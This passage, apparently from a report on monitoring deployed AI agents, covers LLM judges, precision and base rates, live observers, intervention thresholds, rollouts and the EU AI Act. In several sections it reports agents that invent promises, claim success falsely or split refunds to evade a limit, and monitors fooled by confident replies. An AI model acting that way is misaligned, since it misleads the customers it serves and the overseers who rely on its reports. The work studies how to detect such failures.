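A cheaper judge reads only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, but many faults don't appear there. For example, an agent that refunds the right amount without checking eligibility gives the same reply as one that checked. Mohammadi planted four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. A judge that read only the reply detected none of them. It flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often because the text was identical.

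Testing a judge on pairs of runs that differ only in the fault shows whether the fault affects its verdicts. If the judge flags 60% of the faulty runs and 60% of their correct twins, the fault has made no difference to how often it flags a run. Mohammadi also tested a smaller model that flagged 397 of 400 runs, including 99% of the faulty runs and every correct one.

When given the full trace and told to check each step, the larger model flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. When given the same trace but asked to judge only the reply, it caught 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had failed to read the policy.

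Even the step-checking judge usually missed invented promises. In some runs, the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. Mohammadi used four such sentences. The judge flagged one of them, an apology with a voucher, in all eight runs, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool results might help, though Mohammadi didn't test one.

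Running a judge several times and taking a majority vote helps only if its mistakes vary. In Mohammadi's experiment, using three votes tripled the cost but brought no measurable improvement. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three judgements had flagged the run. A model can also repeat a mistake when the same trace is presented to it in different ways. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* found runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong.

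As in Dubey's study, natural failures were harder to detect than planted ones. When a language model drove Mohammadi's support agent for 60 runs, the rules and an outcome check found 13 failures, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged six of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a resolution. The sample is small and comes from a single simulated desk, and the same model drove the agent and judged it.

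### Single steps and whole traces

Suppose a customer returns a £240 coffee machine, and the agent may refund up to £100 without human approval. The agent verifies the customer, finds the order and checks that it is eligible. It then calls the refund tool three times, for £80 each time. Every call is under the limit, goes to the right customer and concerns a genuine return, so a judge that checks one step at a time would pass them all. Together, the payments evade the limit, which a judge reading the whole trace could detect. A rule that added up all refunds for an order would also catch this, but only if an engineer had thought to write it.

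A judge that waits for the whole trace reads it after the money has gone. It could instead read the run so far before each new step, which would let it block the second payment. This takes more computation because the judge rereads the earlier steps each time. For a run of ten steps, it would read 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps instead of ten.

Early signs of failure may also be weak. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which runs would fail from the structure and size of their first 25%, 50% and 75%, without having a model read the text. For customer-service runs from τ-bench, no method reached an AUROC of 0.70, even with the complete trace. For coding runs, a forecast from size alone reached 0.79 after the first quarter, and adding information about how the steps depended on each other barely improved it. But an operator couldn't have used this forecast in real time,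 because nobody knows when a run is a quarter complete until it ends.

Checking how an agent reached its result can greatly lower its measured success rate. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) did not count a run as a success if the agent reached the right result but broke the rules on the way. In retail tasks, this reduced the success rate from 79% to 58% for an agent using GPT-5 and from 68% to 16% for one using a Mistral model. The checks relied partly on a model judge, and human reviewers agreed with 89.3% of the 150 judge assessments they reviewed. The judge's error rate is too low to explain most of the drop for the Mistral agent, but it could explain a fair part of the drop for the GPT-5 agent.

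### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Sensitivity is the share of failed runs that a monitor flags. Specificity is the share of good runs that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged runs that failed. Operators usually choose a monitor for its sensitivity and specificity, but its precision determines what share of the flags people investigate are false alarms.

Suppose that 1% of the shop's 10,000 runs fail, and that a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

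| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged runs are failures, so precision is about 15%. The monitor wrongly flags 5% of good runs, but there are 99 times as many good runs as failures. If 10% of runs failed, the same monitor would flag 900 failures and 450 good runs, so precision would be 67%. To reach 50% precision when 1% of runs fail, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.9% of good runs.

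Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged run. If reviewing a trace takes five minutes, reviewers would find a failure about every 33 minutes among flagged runs, compared with every 500 minutes among random ones, so the monitor is very useful for filling an annotation queue. It would be a poor way to block refunds automatically, because it would stop 495 good runs to prevent 90 bad ones.

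When failures are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms. Lù and colleagues used a model to check agent runs for unintended side effects, such as buying products nobody had requested. One version, using GPT-4o mini, flagged 71% of the runs with side effects, but only about 7% of its flags were correct.

A small test can't establish that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of the 95% interval). If 5% of runs had faults, the share of alarms that were correct would be 100% at the observed rates but 55% at that upper limit.

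### Estimating the true failure rate

The shop's monitor flagged 5.85% of runs when only 1% had failed. If the shop knows the monitor's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards to the true rate. Flags come from failed runs that the monitor catches and good runs that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the failure rate gives

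flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × failure rate + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, the formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

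The monitor's output alone isn't enough to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. A flag rate of 5.85% could come from a monitor with 94.15% specificity and an agent that never fails, or from a perfect monitor and an agent that fails in 5.85% of runs. To tell these cases apart, people have to label a sample of runs and compare their labels with the monitor's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this procedure for model judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels and a method for choosing which runs to label.

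When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity has a large effect on the estimated failure rate. If the shop estimated the specificity from its labels as 96% instead of 95%, the formula would give a failure rate of 2.2%. An estimate of 94% would give −0.2%, which is impossible. To estimate the failure rate to within half a percentage point, the shop would need about 10,000 labelled good runs. It could get the same margin without the monitor by having people label 1,500 random runs.

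Other methods use the human labels more efficiently by starting with the judge's verdicts on all runs, then adjusting for the average difference between human and judge labels in a random sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describe versions of this. For the shop, the best such adjustment would reduce the 1,500 labels by only about 13%, because most of the monitor's flags are false. If 30% of runs failed, the same monitor would save about 70% of the labels, so judges reduce the human labeling needed to measure common failures much more than rare ones.

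The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because its denominator is then close to zero. This happens with any monitor that flags good and failed runs equally often, such as Mohammadi's smaller judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* states that the estimate becomes unstable even before the sum gets that close to 1.

The correction also fails when the monitor's error rates have changed since people labelled the sample. Reusing old labels for a new agent assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both agents. After an update to the software that ran the model, Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged between 20% and 26% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, down from between 34% and 76%, even though its instructions and the runs were the same. Sensitivity also depends on the mix of failures. If a judge catches skipped eligibility checks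 but misses invented promises, its overall sensitivity will fall as skipped checks become rarer and invented promises more common. The shop therefore needs fresh labels after any such change. If reviewers disagree about what counts as a failure, the corrected rate will be uncertain too.

### How well judges read agent traces

In 2025, language models were poor at finding errors in long traces. *TRAIL* contains 148 traces with 841 errors labelled by people. The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on identifying both the type and location of errors in research tasks, and 5% in software repairs. Performance tended to fall as traces got longer, and three of the models couldn't process the software traces, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

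Deciding whether a run succeeded was easier but still unreliable. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on web agents, and about 30% of the runs that the most precise judge passed had failed. These agents failed often, and failures would make up a smaller share of the passed runs if the agent were more reliable.

Newer models do better, but locating the mistake remains difficult. Zhao and colleagues gave models 126 failed runs and asked which step contained the decisive mistake. GPT-5.5 chose the same step as human annotators in 45% of runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested separately, scored between 45% and 50%. The researchers cut each step to 1,500 characters, so missing evidence may explain some of the wrong answers. The tasks and scoring also differ from those in *TRAIL*, so the results don't measure how much models have improved.

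Even a label that people accept may not identify the cause. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting coding agents from different points in 107 failed runs. If a step had ruined the run, the agent's chance of success should have been lower after it than before. The chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps that four leading model judges had blamed, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. An engineer should therefore treat the step a judge names only as a place to start reading the run.

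Judges are also too easily persuaded by an agent's account of its own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when the database shows they failed. In customer-service tests, judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. In AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated personal apps, the agents wrote no closing messages, but judges treated longer and more complex runs as a sign of success. The best judge there had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

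This seems to conflict with the perfect score that Mohammadi's judge achieved on many planted faults, but those faults broke a written procedure and the evidence was in the trace. Judges have a harder task when they must infer whether an action took effect. For a refund, the shop would do better to check the payment ledger than to use a more capable judge.

### An observer in a live system

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) gives the fullest account of a monitor's own errors. Wu runs an agent system that writes digests and analyses. In earlier work, Wu found that people reading the system's output discovered about 70% of its silent failures. The new study tried to automate some of that reading, focusing on cases in which the system turned an internal error into believable text. In one case, the system received an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist.

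The observer first applies five fixed rules drawn from past incidents. They check for signs such as error codes in a finished report or a filler sentence repeated three times. When a rule fires, a model judge reads the report and must quote its evidence word for word. The software discards any quotation that isn't in the report, and if none remcontain a match, it drops the judge's finding. On days when no rule fires, the observer makes no model calls.

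Wu labelled 24 past incidents by whether a judge that reads the system's output could have detected them. Three were fully visible and five were partly visible. Even a better judge would have missed the other 16, because they left no trace in text that users read. For example, a program might have stopped without warning, or someone might have forgotten to install an update.

Wu then tested the five rules without the model judge. They caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four sound reports, but missed all four failures that Wu had held out because no rule covered them, such as an invented conference acceptance. The perfect score on known failures is unsurprising, since Wu had written the rules to catch them. Wu did confirm that each rule was necessary by switching it off and seeing the failure get through. The other two tests had only four cases each, so the true false-alarm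 rate and the true detection rate for new failures could each be as high as 53%.

Wu first ran the observer with alerts turned off. On the first day it wrongly flagged a repeated star rating as filler text, and Wu corrected the rule. It then flagged nothing for 26 days. Wu had decided beforehand that a period without flags would be enough to justify turning on alerts, and did so on 25 July 2026.

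The live study counted 12 days, from 27 July to 7 August, and the observer flagged nothing. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, is therefore undefined. Wu had committed to reporting such a result as a lack of evidence, and did. Nobody found a failure of the relevant kind in those 12 days either, so there may have been nothing to detect. Wu states in the abstract that the rules for analysis were fixed before the live period began, but in the paper dates them to 31 July, four days after the first counted day. Elsewhere Wu claims only that nobody had read the data when the rules were fixed.

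The observer flagged nothing in 56 further daily records up to 5 October. That is less reassuring because on 18 August Wu noticed that a nightly report contained two false ratings of source reliability, one invented and one inflated. The observer was supposed to find believable falsehoods like these, but none of its rules could detect them. Wu added a sixth rule the same day.

The observer also had ten silent failures by the end of the study. For five days it scanned three disabled jobs instead of the live ones while logging success. It wrongly flagged a complete report as cut off because it had read only the first 2,000 characters. For about two months, its tests added invented failures to the records that Wu planned to use as evidence. Just before turning on alerts, Wu discovered that the switch wasn't connected to anything. Once alerts were on, the software added the observer's verdicts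 only after preparing the request for a quality score, so they couldn't affect the score.

The observer's normal operation helped reveal only one of these failures, when a stale warning led Wu to investigate the disabled jobs. Wu found the rest mainly by auditing the code and reading the observer's reports sceptically. The first draft of the paper listed eight failures. Wu found two more by checking the draft against the record of code changes, and an eleventh surfaced after the study ended, so ten is best read as a minimum.

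This study covers one system and was done by its operator, so it can't establish how often observers fail elsewhere. Wu and a Claude model built the observer, labelled the incidents and wrote the paper, with no independent annotator. They had also improved the system in response to the same incidents they used to design the rules, which may have left the observer with less to find. Publishing unfavourable results makes the account more credible, but an operator can report only the failures it has noticed. Wu has released the code and the labelled incidents so that others can repeat the offline tests. Testing the observer elsewhere would require incidents from another system, labelled by people who didn't build it.

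## From a detected problem to an intervention

Even if Wu's observer had flagged every invented report, nothing would have changed, because the switch meant to turn on its alerts had no effect. The shop would have the same problem if its monitor caught every problem but sent alerts to an inbox nobody reads at weekends.

### Who acts, when and how

Suppose a monitor detects at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that the agent is overpaying customers who used gift cards. The shop needs a named owner who has to respond to that alert, and a threshold for when she should act. She needs the authority to act without waking a director, and a working way to intervene, such as a recently tested switch that turns off the refund tool. If any of these is missing, the overpayments will probably continue until Monday.

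In workshops that Rao and colleagues held, one participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others wanted operators to agree on a normal level of performance and on how large a deviation should trigger a review or correction.

The shop can set a threshold by comparing the cost of acting with the cost of waiting. Suppose a real fault produces 100 overpayments a day, averaging £100 each, for a loss of £10,000. If the owner switches off the refund tool, staff have to issue the day's 400 refunds by hand at £5 each, which costs £2,000. If p is the probability that the alert is genuine, she should switch off the tool before investigating when

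p × £10,000 > £2,000

or when p is above 20%. Both costs grow with time, so the answer is the same for an hour as for a day. If half of such alerts have been genuine in the past, she should act first and investigate afterwards. If only one in ten has been, she should investigate first. The threshold should be much lower for harm that the shop can't repair, such as showing customers each other's addresses.

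The owner also has to choose how much to stop. Blocking one step prevents a single refund and lets the conversation continue. Pausing the run stops everything the agent is doing for that customer, but may leave the work half finished, with the order marked as returned but no refund paid. Limiting access, for example by switching off the refund tool, protects all customers while the agent continues to answer product questions.

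Rolling back restores an earlier version of the agent for everyone, which only helps if the fault came with the new version. If the agent is overpaying because someone entered a wrong price in the catalogue, the old version will overpay too. Rolling back also takes time (about 24 hours for GPT-4o) and doesn't recover money already overpaid. Sometimes it is impossible. One workshop participant noted that developers can't retract open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

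### Checking before or after the action

Whether to hold an action for a check or inspect it afterwards depends on how harmful a delay would be and how much of any damage from the action the operator could repair.

Suppose 1% of the shop's 400 daily refunds are £100 too large, and a model judge catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the correct ones. It will flag about 3.6 bad refunds and 19.8 good ones a day. A clerk has to review these flags whether the judge runs before or after payment, so the timing mainly affects who waits and what the shop can recover.

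If the judge runs before payment, about 20 customers a day wait for money the shop owes them. If each delay costs the shop £5 in goodwill, the total is £99 a day. If the judge runs afterwards, the shop has already paid out £360 too much in the cases the judge catches. When the shop can recover a share r of that money, holding refunds is cheaper if

£360 × (1 − r) > £99

which means that r is below 72.5%. A shop that recovers nine-tenths of its overpayments should check afterwards. One that recovers half should check first. For a disclosed address, r is zero, so there is a strong case for checking the reply before the customer sees it.

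The check also takes time. Mohammadi's judge needed about ten seconds per trace, which a customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice. But if the shop ran a check that slow before each of ten steps, the conversation would take about 100 seconds longer, so it makes sense to hold only the actions that are hard to reverse.

The shop must also decide what happens when the judge is unavailable. If refunds go ahead without it, they lose that protection, perhaps without anyone noticing. If refunds wait, customers can't get them until the judge is back. Waiting is probably better for refunds, while answers to product questions can go ahead.

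Some evidence, such as a payment that fails overnight, doesn't exist until after the agent acts, so the shop needs later checks even if it holds every refund.

The shop can also delay the point at which an action becomes hard to reverse. If the refund tool queues payments and the shop sends them at six each evening, a clerk can review all the flags together at five and still stop a bad payment. The customer receives her money a few hours later, which she may not mind.

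### Staged rollouts

A staged rollout gives a new version to a small share of users before the rest, so that a fault affects fewer people. The number of affected sessions is

sessions per day × share of traffic × failure rate × days until rollback

If a new version of an agent serves all 100,000 sessions a day, fails in 0.5% of them and is rolled back after 15 days, it fails in 100,000 × 0.005 × 15 = 7,500 sessions. If the operator releases it to only 5% of traffic for the same period, it fails in 375.

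That comparison assumes that the operator finds the fault equally quickly in both cases. An operator that waits for a fixed number of complaints will take longer to find it in a smaller release, because complaints arrive more slowly. Suppose the operator investigates after 50 complaints, 2% of affected users complain, and finding the cause and rolling back takes another ten days. The fault must affect 2,500 users to produce 50 complaints, whatever the size of the release.

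| | Full release | 5% release |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 500 | 25 |
| Days until 50 complaints | 5 | 100 |
| Failures before detection | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Failures in the next ten days | 5,000 | 250 |
| Total failures | 7,500 | 2,750 |

The smaller release avoids 4,750 failures, all of which would have occurred between detection and rollback, but the fault stays in production for 110 days instead of 15.

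Few operators would keep a release at 5% for 100 days. If this one moves to a full release after 14 quiet days, the fault will have caused 350 failures and about seven complaints by then. The other 43 complaints require 2,150 more failures, which take just over four days at full traffic, and the ten days until rollback add 5,000. The total is again 7,500, so the staged rollout has prevented no failures.

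A staged rollout works much better when detection doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. If reviewers read 200 random traces of the new version each day, they will find an average of one failure a day whether the version handles 5,000 sessions or 100,000. The operator can then detect the fault as quickly in the small release as in the full one, and gets nearly all of the twentyfold reduction in failures before detection. It therefore makes sense to have people read traces early in a rollout, even though few failures have occurred by then.

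The first users should also resemble the rest. If the shop starts with its own employees, who buy at a staff discount and never use gift cards, two weeks without problems won't show whether gift-card refunds work.

### Too many alerts

When a monitor raises more alerts than people can investigate, a less sensitive setting can help them find more failures. The monitor described earlier flagged 585 of the shop's 10,000 daily runs, including 90 of the 100 failures. Checking every flagged run would take 49 hours at five minutes each. If a reviewer has time for only 100 and picks them at random, she will find about 15 failures. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 100 runs, of which 50 are failures. The monitor now misses half of the failures instead of a tenth, but the reviewer can check every flagged run and find all 50, more than three times as many as before.

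This calculation assumes that she checks the hundredth alert as carefully as the first. We have little direct evidence on how people overseeing agents respond to a stream of monitor alerts, but medicine has a long record of similar problems. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Clinicians overrode 49–96% of the warnings. Many overrides were probably correct, for example when a warning concerned a drug the patient already took safely, so these percentages aren't error rates.

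*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence of overload. Among 112 primary-care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and it also fell when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after approving many harmless ones.

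Clinicians receive these warnings while treating a patient, whereas someone monitoring an agent may have no other task. That person could therefore handle more alerts, but would also have more time to get used to false ones.

The shop can reduce the load by grouping flags that share a likely cause. Sixty flags about gift-card refunds would become one alert, although a second fault in the group may go unnoticed. The shop can also reserve immediate alerts for problems that someone should act on within the hour and send the rest to an annotation queue, if the queue has no backlog. Alerts that never lead to action are good candidates for removal.

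### Turning an incident into a regression test

A regression test checks that a known failure hasn't returned. To build one from the gift-card incident, an engineer uses the trace to recreate the conditions the agent faced, including the order, the gift-card balance and the refund policy in force that day. She replaces the real refund tool with a copy that behaves the same way but moves no money. She then adds a code check that the agent refunds the correct amount, £40.

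She should run the test on the faulty version first. If the faulty version passes, the test hasn't reproduced the problem, perhaps because the copied tool is stricter than the real one.

One pass after the repair isn't enough to show that it worked, because the agent's behaviour varies between attempts. Suppose the faulty agent overpaid in 30% of attempts at this order. Without any repair, it would pass a single attempt 70% of the time, but it would pass nine in a row only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). Nine clean attempts are therefore reasonable evidence that the repair has reduced the failure rate on this order.

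They provide very little evidence about other orders. An engineer might have fixed the problem by adding an instruction to subtract gift-card payments, but the agent might still overpay customers who used store credit. She can improve the test by adding variations, such as two gift cards, store credit or a partial return, but these cover only the failures she could imagine after seeing the first one.

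A collection of regression tests also gives a misleading impression of overall reliability. Suppose the shop has 40 tests and the agent passes them all. Even if 40 runs chosen at random from live use were all clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. The shop's tests are weaker evidence than that because they cover faults it has already found and repaired, so the agent ought to pass them. Wu's fixed rules likewise caught only the incidents they were based on.

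Regression tests are still worth having because a later change to the model or its instructions can easily bring back an old fault. But they need updating. If the shop changes its refund policy, a test based on the old policy will fail an agent that correctly follows the new one, and engineers who get used to ignoring that failure may also ignore a real fault.

### Obstacles that practitioners report

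NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) collects the many obstacles operators face before they can intervene. It draws on 87 papers and a series of online workshops held in April and May 2025. The literature review began with 23 of the papers and found the rest through citations and suggestions. The workshops included 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of more than 250.

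The team drafted its categories from its own reading and from the output of three language models it used to sort the papers' abstracts. Workshop participants criticised the draft, and two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements into the revised categories. The team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

| Category | What operators measure | An obstacle to measuring it |
|---|---|---|
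| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers for comparison arrive late, cost too much or don't exist |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of interactions with people | Operators know little about who the users are and what they intend |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
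| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Rules change often and vary between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any one incident |

Other obstacles affect every category. Monitoring costs money, qualified staff are hard to find, and people struggle to keep up with a system that gains users quickly. Participants also said that vendors release new features faster than customers can learn to monitor them.

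Several obstacles make it hard to act on what monitoring finds. The evidence is often divided between companies. A shop may have a record of its agent's tool calls, while only the vendor knows that the model changed. Privacy law or a contract may prevent the two from sharing logs. Participants were also unsure where to report bad behaviour by a model, rather than an ordinary security flaw. They said that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

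The workshops took place by invitation or through the consortium, and nobody recorded them, so the quotations come from notes. The report is therefore good evidence that practitioners encounter these problems, but not of how common each one is or how much harm it causes. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and the team suggests that researchers may have neglected them.

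### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The refund agent probably falls outside both, but an agent that screened the shop's job applicants would usually count as high-risk.

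The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from a deployer, which uses it. A shop that built its own recruitment agent would be both. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions;
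- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed;
- report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

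Article 26 therefore requires deployers to make someone responsible, give that person authority, and take action. It is much less definite about when they must act, because each deployer has to judge when it has "reason to consider" that there is a risk. The relevant risks are to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a recruitment agent that is merely slow and unhelpful wouldn't trigger the duty to suspend.

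Article 72 requires providers to run a monitoring system based on a written plan, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains that reports should allow authorities to take corrective measures in time. The deadlines range from two to 15 days depending on the type and severity of the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The deadline period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a failure that nobody notices can continue for months before the period begins.

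None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the main high-risk rules. Its preamble gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and procedures as the reasons. Article 26 is unchanged, but it now applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

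It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply, because the new dates cover only the first three sections of Chapter III and these two articles are in a different chapter. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so the sensible reading is that the provider's duties start on the same two dates. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives those dates for incident reporting.

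The European Union also changed some details of the provider's duties. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, which gives providers of Annex III systems three months to use it. A company that develops both the model and the system built on it will usually report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

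Many agents already in use may be exempt from these duties for longer. A high-risk system that enters service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private employer could keep using an old recruitment agent outside the rules indefinitely, but operators replace models and tools so often that few agents are likely to stay unchanged for long.

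## Quality failures found after release

Operators change their agents often, and many of the best-documented quality failures began with such a change. The cause was usually a change to something around the model, such as the servers that ran it, its standing instructions or the way it stored a conversation.

### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic, 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse replies. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the complaints to three bugs in the systems that ran the models. The bugs affected ordinary chats as well as Claude Code.

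| Bug | Effect on replies | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Lower quality | 5 August | 4 September, with the rollout complete by 18 September |
| A wrong setting made unlikely words too probable | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and syntax errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| A shortcut for finding the likeliest next words sometimes lost the likeliest one | The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

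The routing bug first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there for the rest of the conversation. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message, while others noticed nothing, so user reports seemed to contradict each other.

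This bug misrouted 0.8% of requests, which would have been very hard to detect from a test score. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the success rate on single-request tasks would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. By the earlier estimate for coding agents, detecting even a one-point drop takes about 36 attempts at the full test set with each version. The tests could also have revealed the bug only if they went through the faulty routing. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

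The third bug was hard to reproduce for a different reason. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together), and it could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools. An earlier workaround had also been hiding it. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the most likely next word sometimes vanished from the model's options. In August they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the second fault.

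Before release, Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, then tried the changes on a small group of users. The evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a faulty line may see the error message, correct the line and still pass the test.

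Users noticed the problem first, but their early complaints looked much like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

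Anthropic twice announced a fix before the fault was gone from every model. In its first notice, which Willison quotes, the company reported 56.5 hours of degraded replies from Claude Opus 4.1, ending on 28 August, and said it had rolled back the change responsible. Those dates match the bug that produced stray characters, which continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September. On 9 September, the company reported in its running log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two bugs. Three days later, after noticing user reports that fitted one of the bugs, it added that this bug also affected Opus 3.

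This case is strong evidence that user feedback revealed failures Anthropic's tests had missed. It is weaker evidence that offline tests couldn't have found them, at least for the stray characters, because software can easily check an English reply for Thai script. Anthropic later added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

### Three changes to Claude Code, 2026

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model. The company writes that it could immediately rule out server problems, which had taken weeks to diagnose in 2025. The checks it promised after those earlier bugs may have helped it do so, though it doesn't say this.

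In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in the product, and many users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. After more complaints, it reversed the change on 7 April.

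Offline tests had measured this loss of quality, so InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is mistaken in listing it among the issues that internal evaluations failed to catch. The tests couldn't measure how much users would mind. Even the feedback was ambiguous about this, since people who kept the medium setting may have preferred faster replies or may never have looked at the setting.

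Anthropic released the second change on 26 March to make sessions cheaper to resume after more than an hour's inactivity, but it contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. The change was supposed to remove old reasoning once and then keep the full history again. Instead, it removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent carried on working with less and less of the reasoning behind its approach, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

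Several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the software displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April, after 15 days.

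An offline test could probably have caught this bug if someone had thought to set the clock forward by an hour, send three more messages and check that the reasoning from each was still there. Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The company doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 flags sound code by mistake, so we can't tell whether engineers would have acted on its warning.

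### Would broader offline tests have been enough?

The third change best supports the objection that better testing would have made monitoring unnecessary. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so when Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added an instruction to Claude Code limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task required more, 100 words in a final reply. Staff had tested the instruction for several weeks, and the evaluations they ran showed no loss of quality.

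While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the standing instructions to see what each one did, this time using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, after four days. An offline test therefore found the fault. Live use contributed less directly, through complaints that had prompted the investigation weeks before this change was made.

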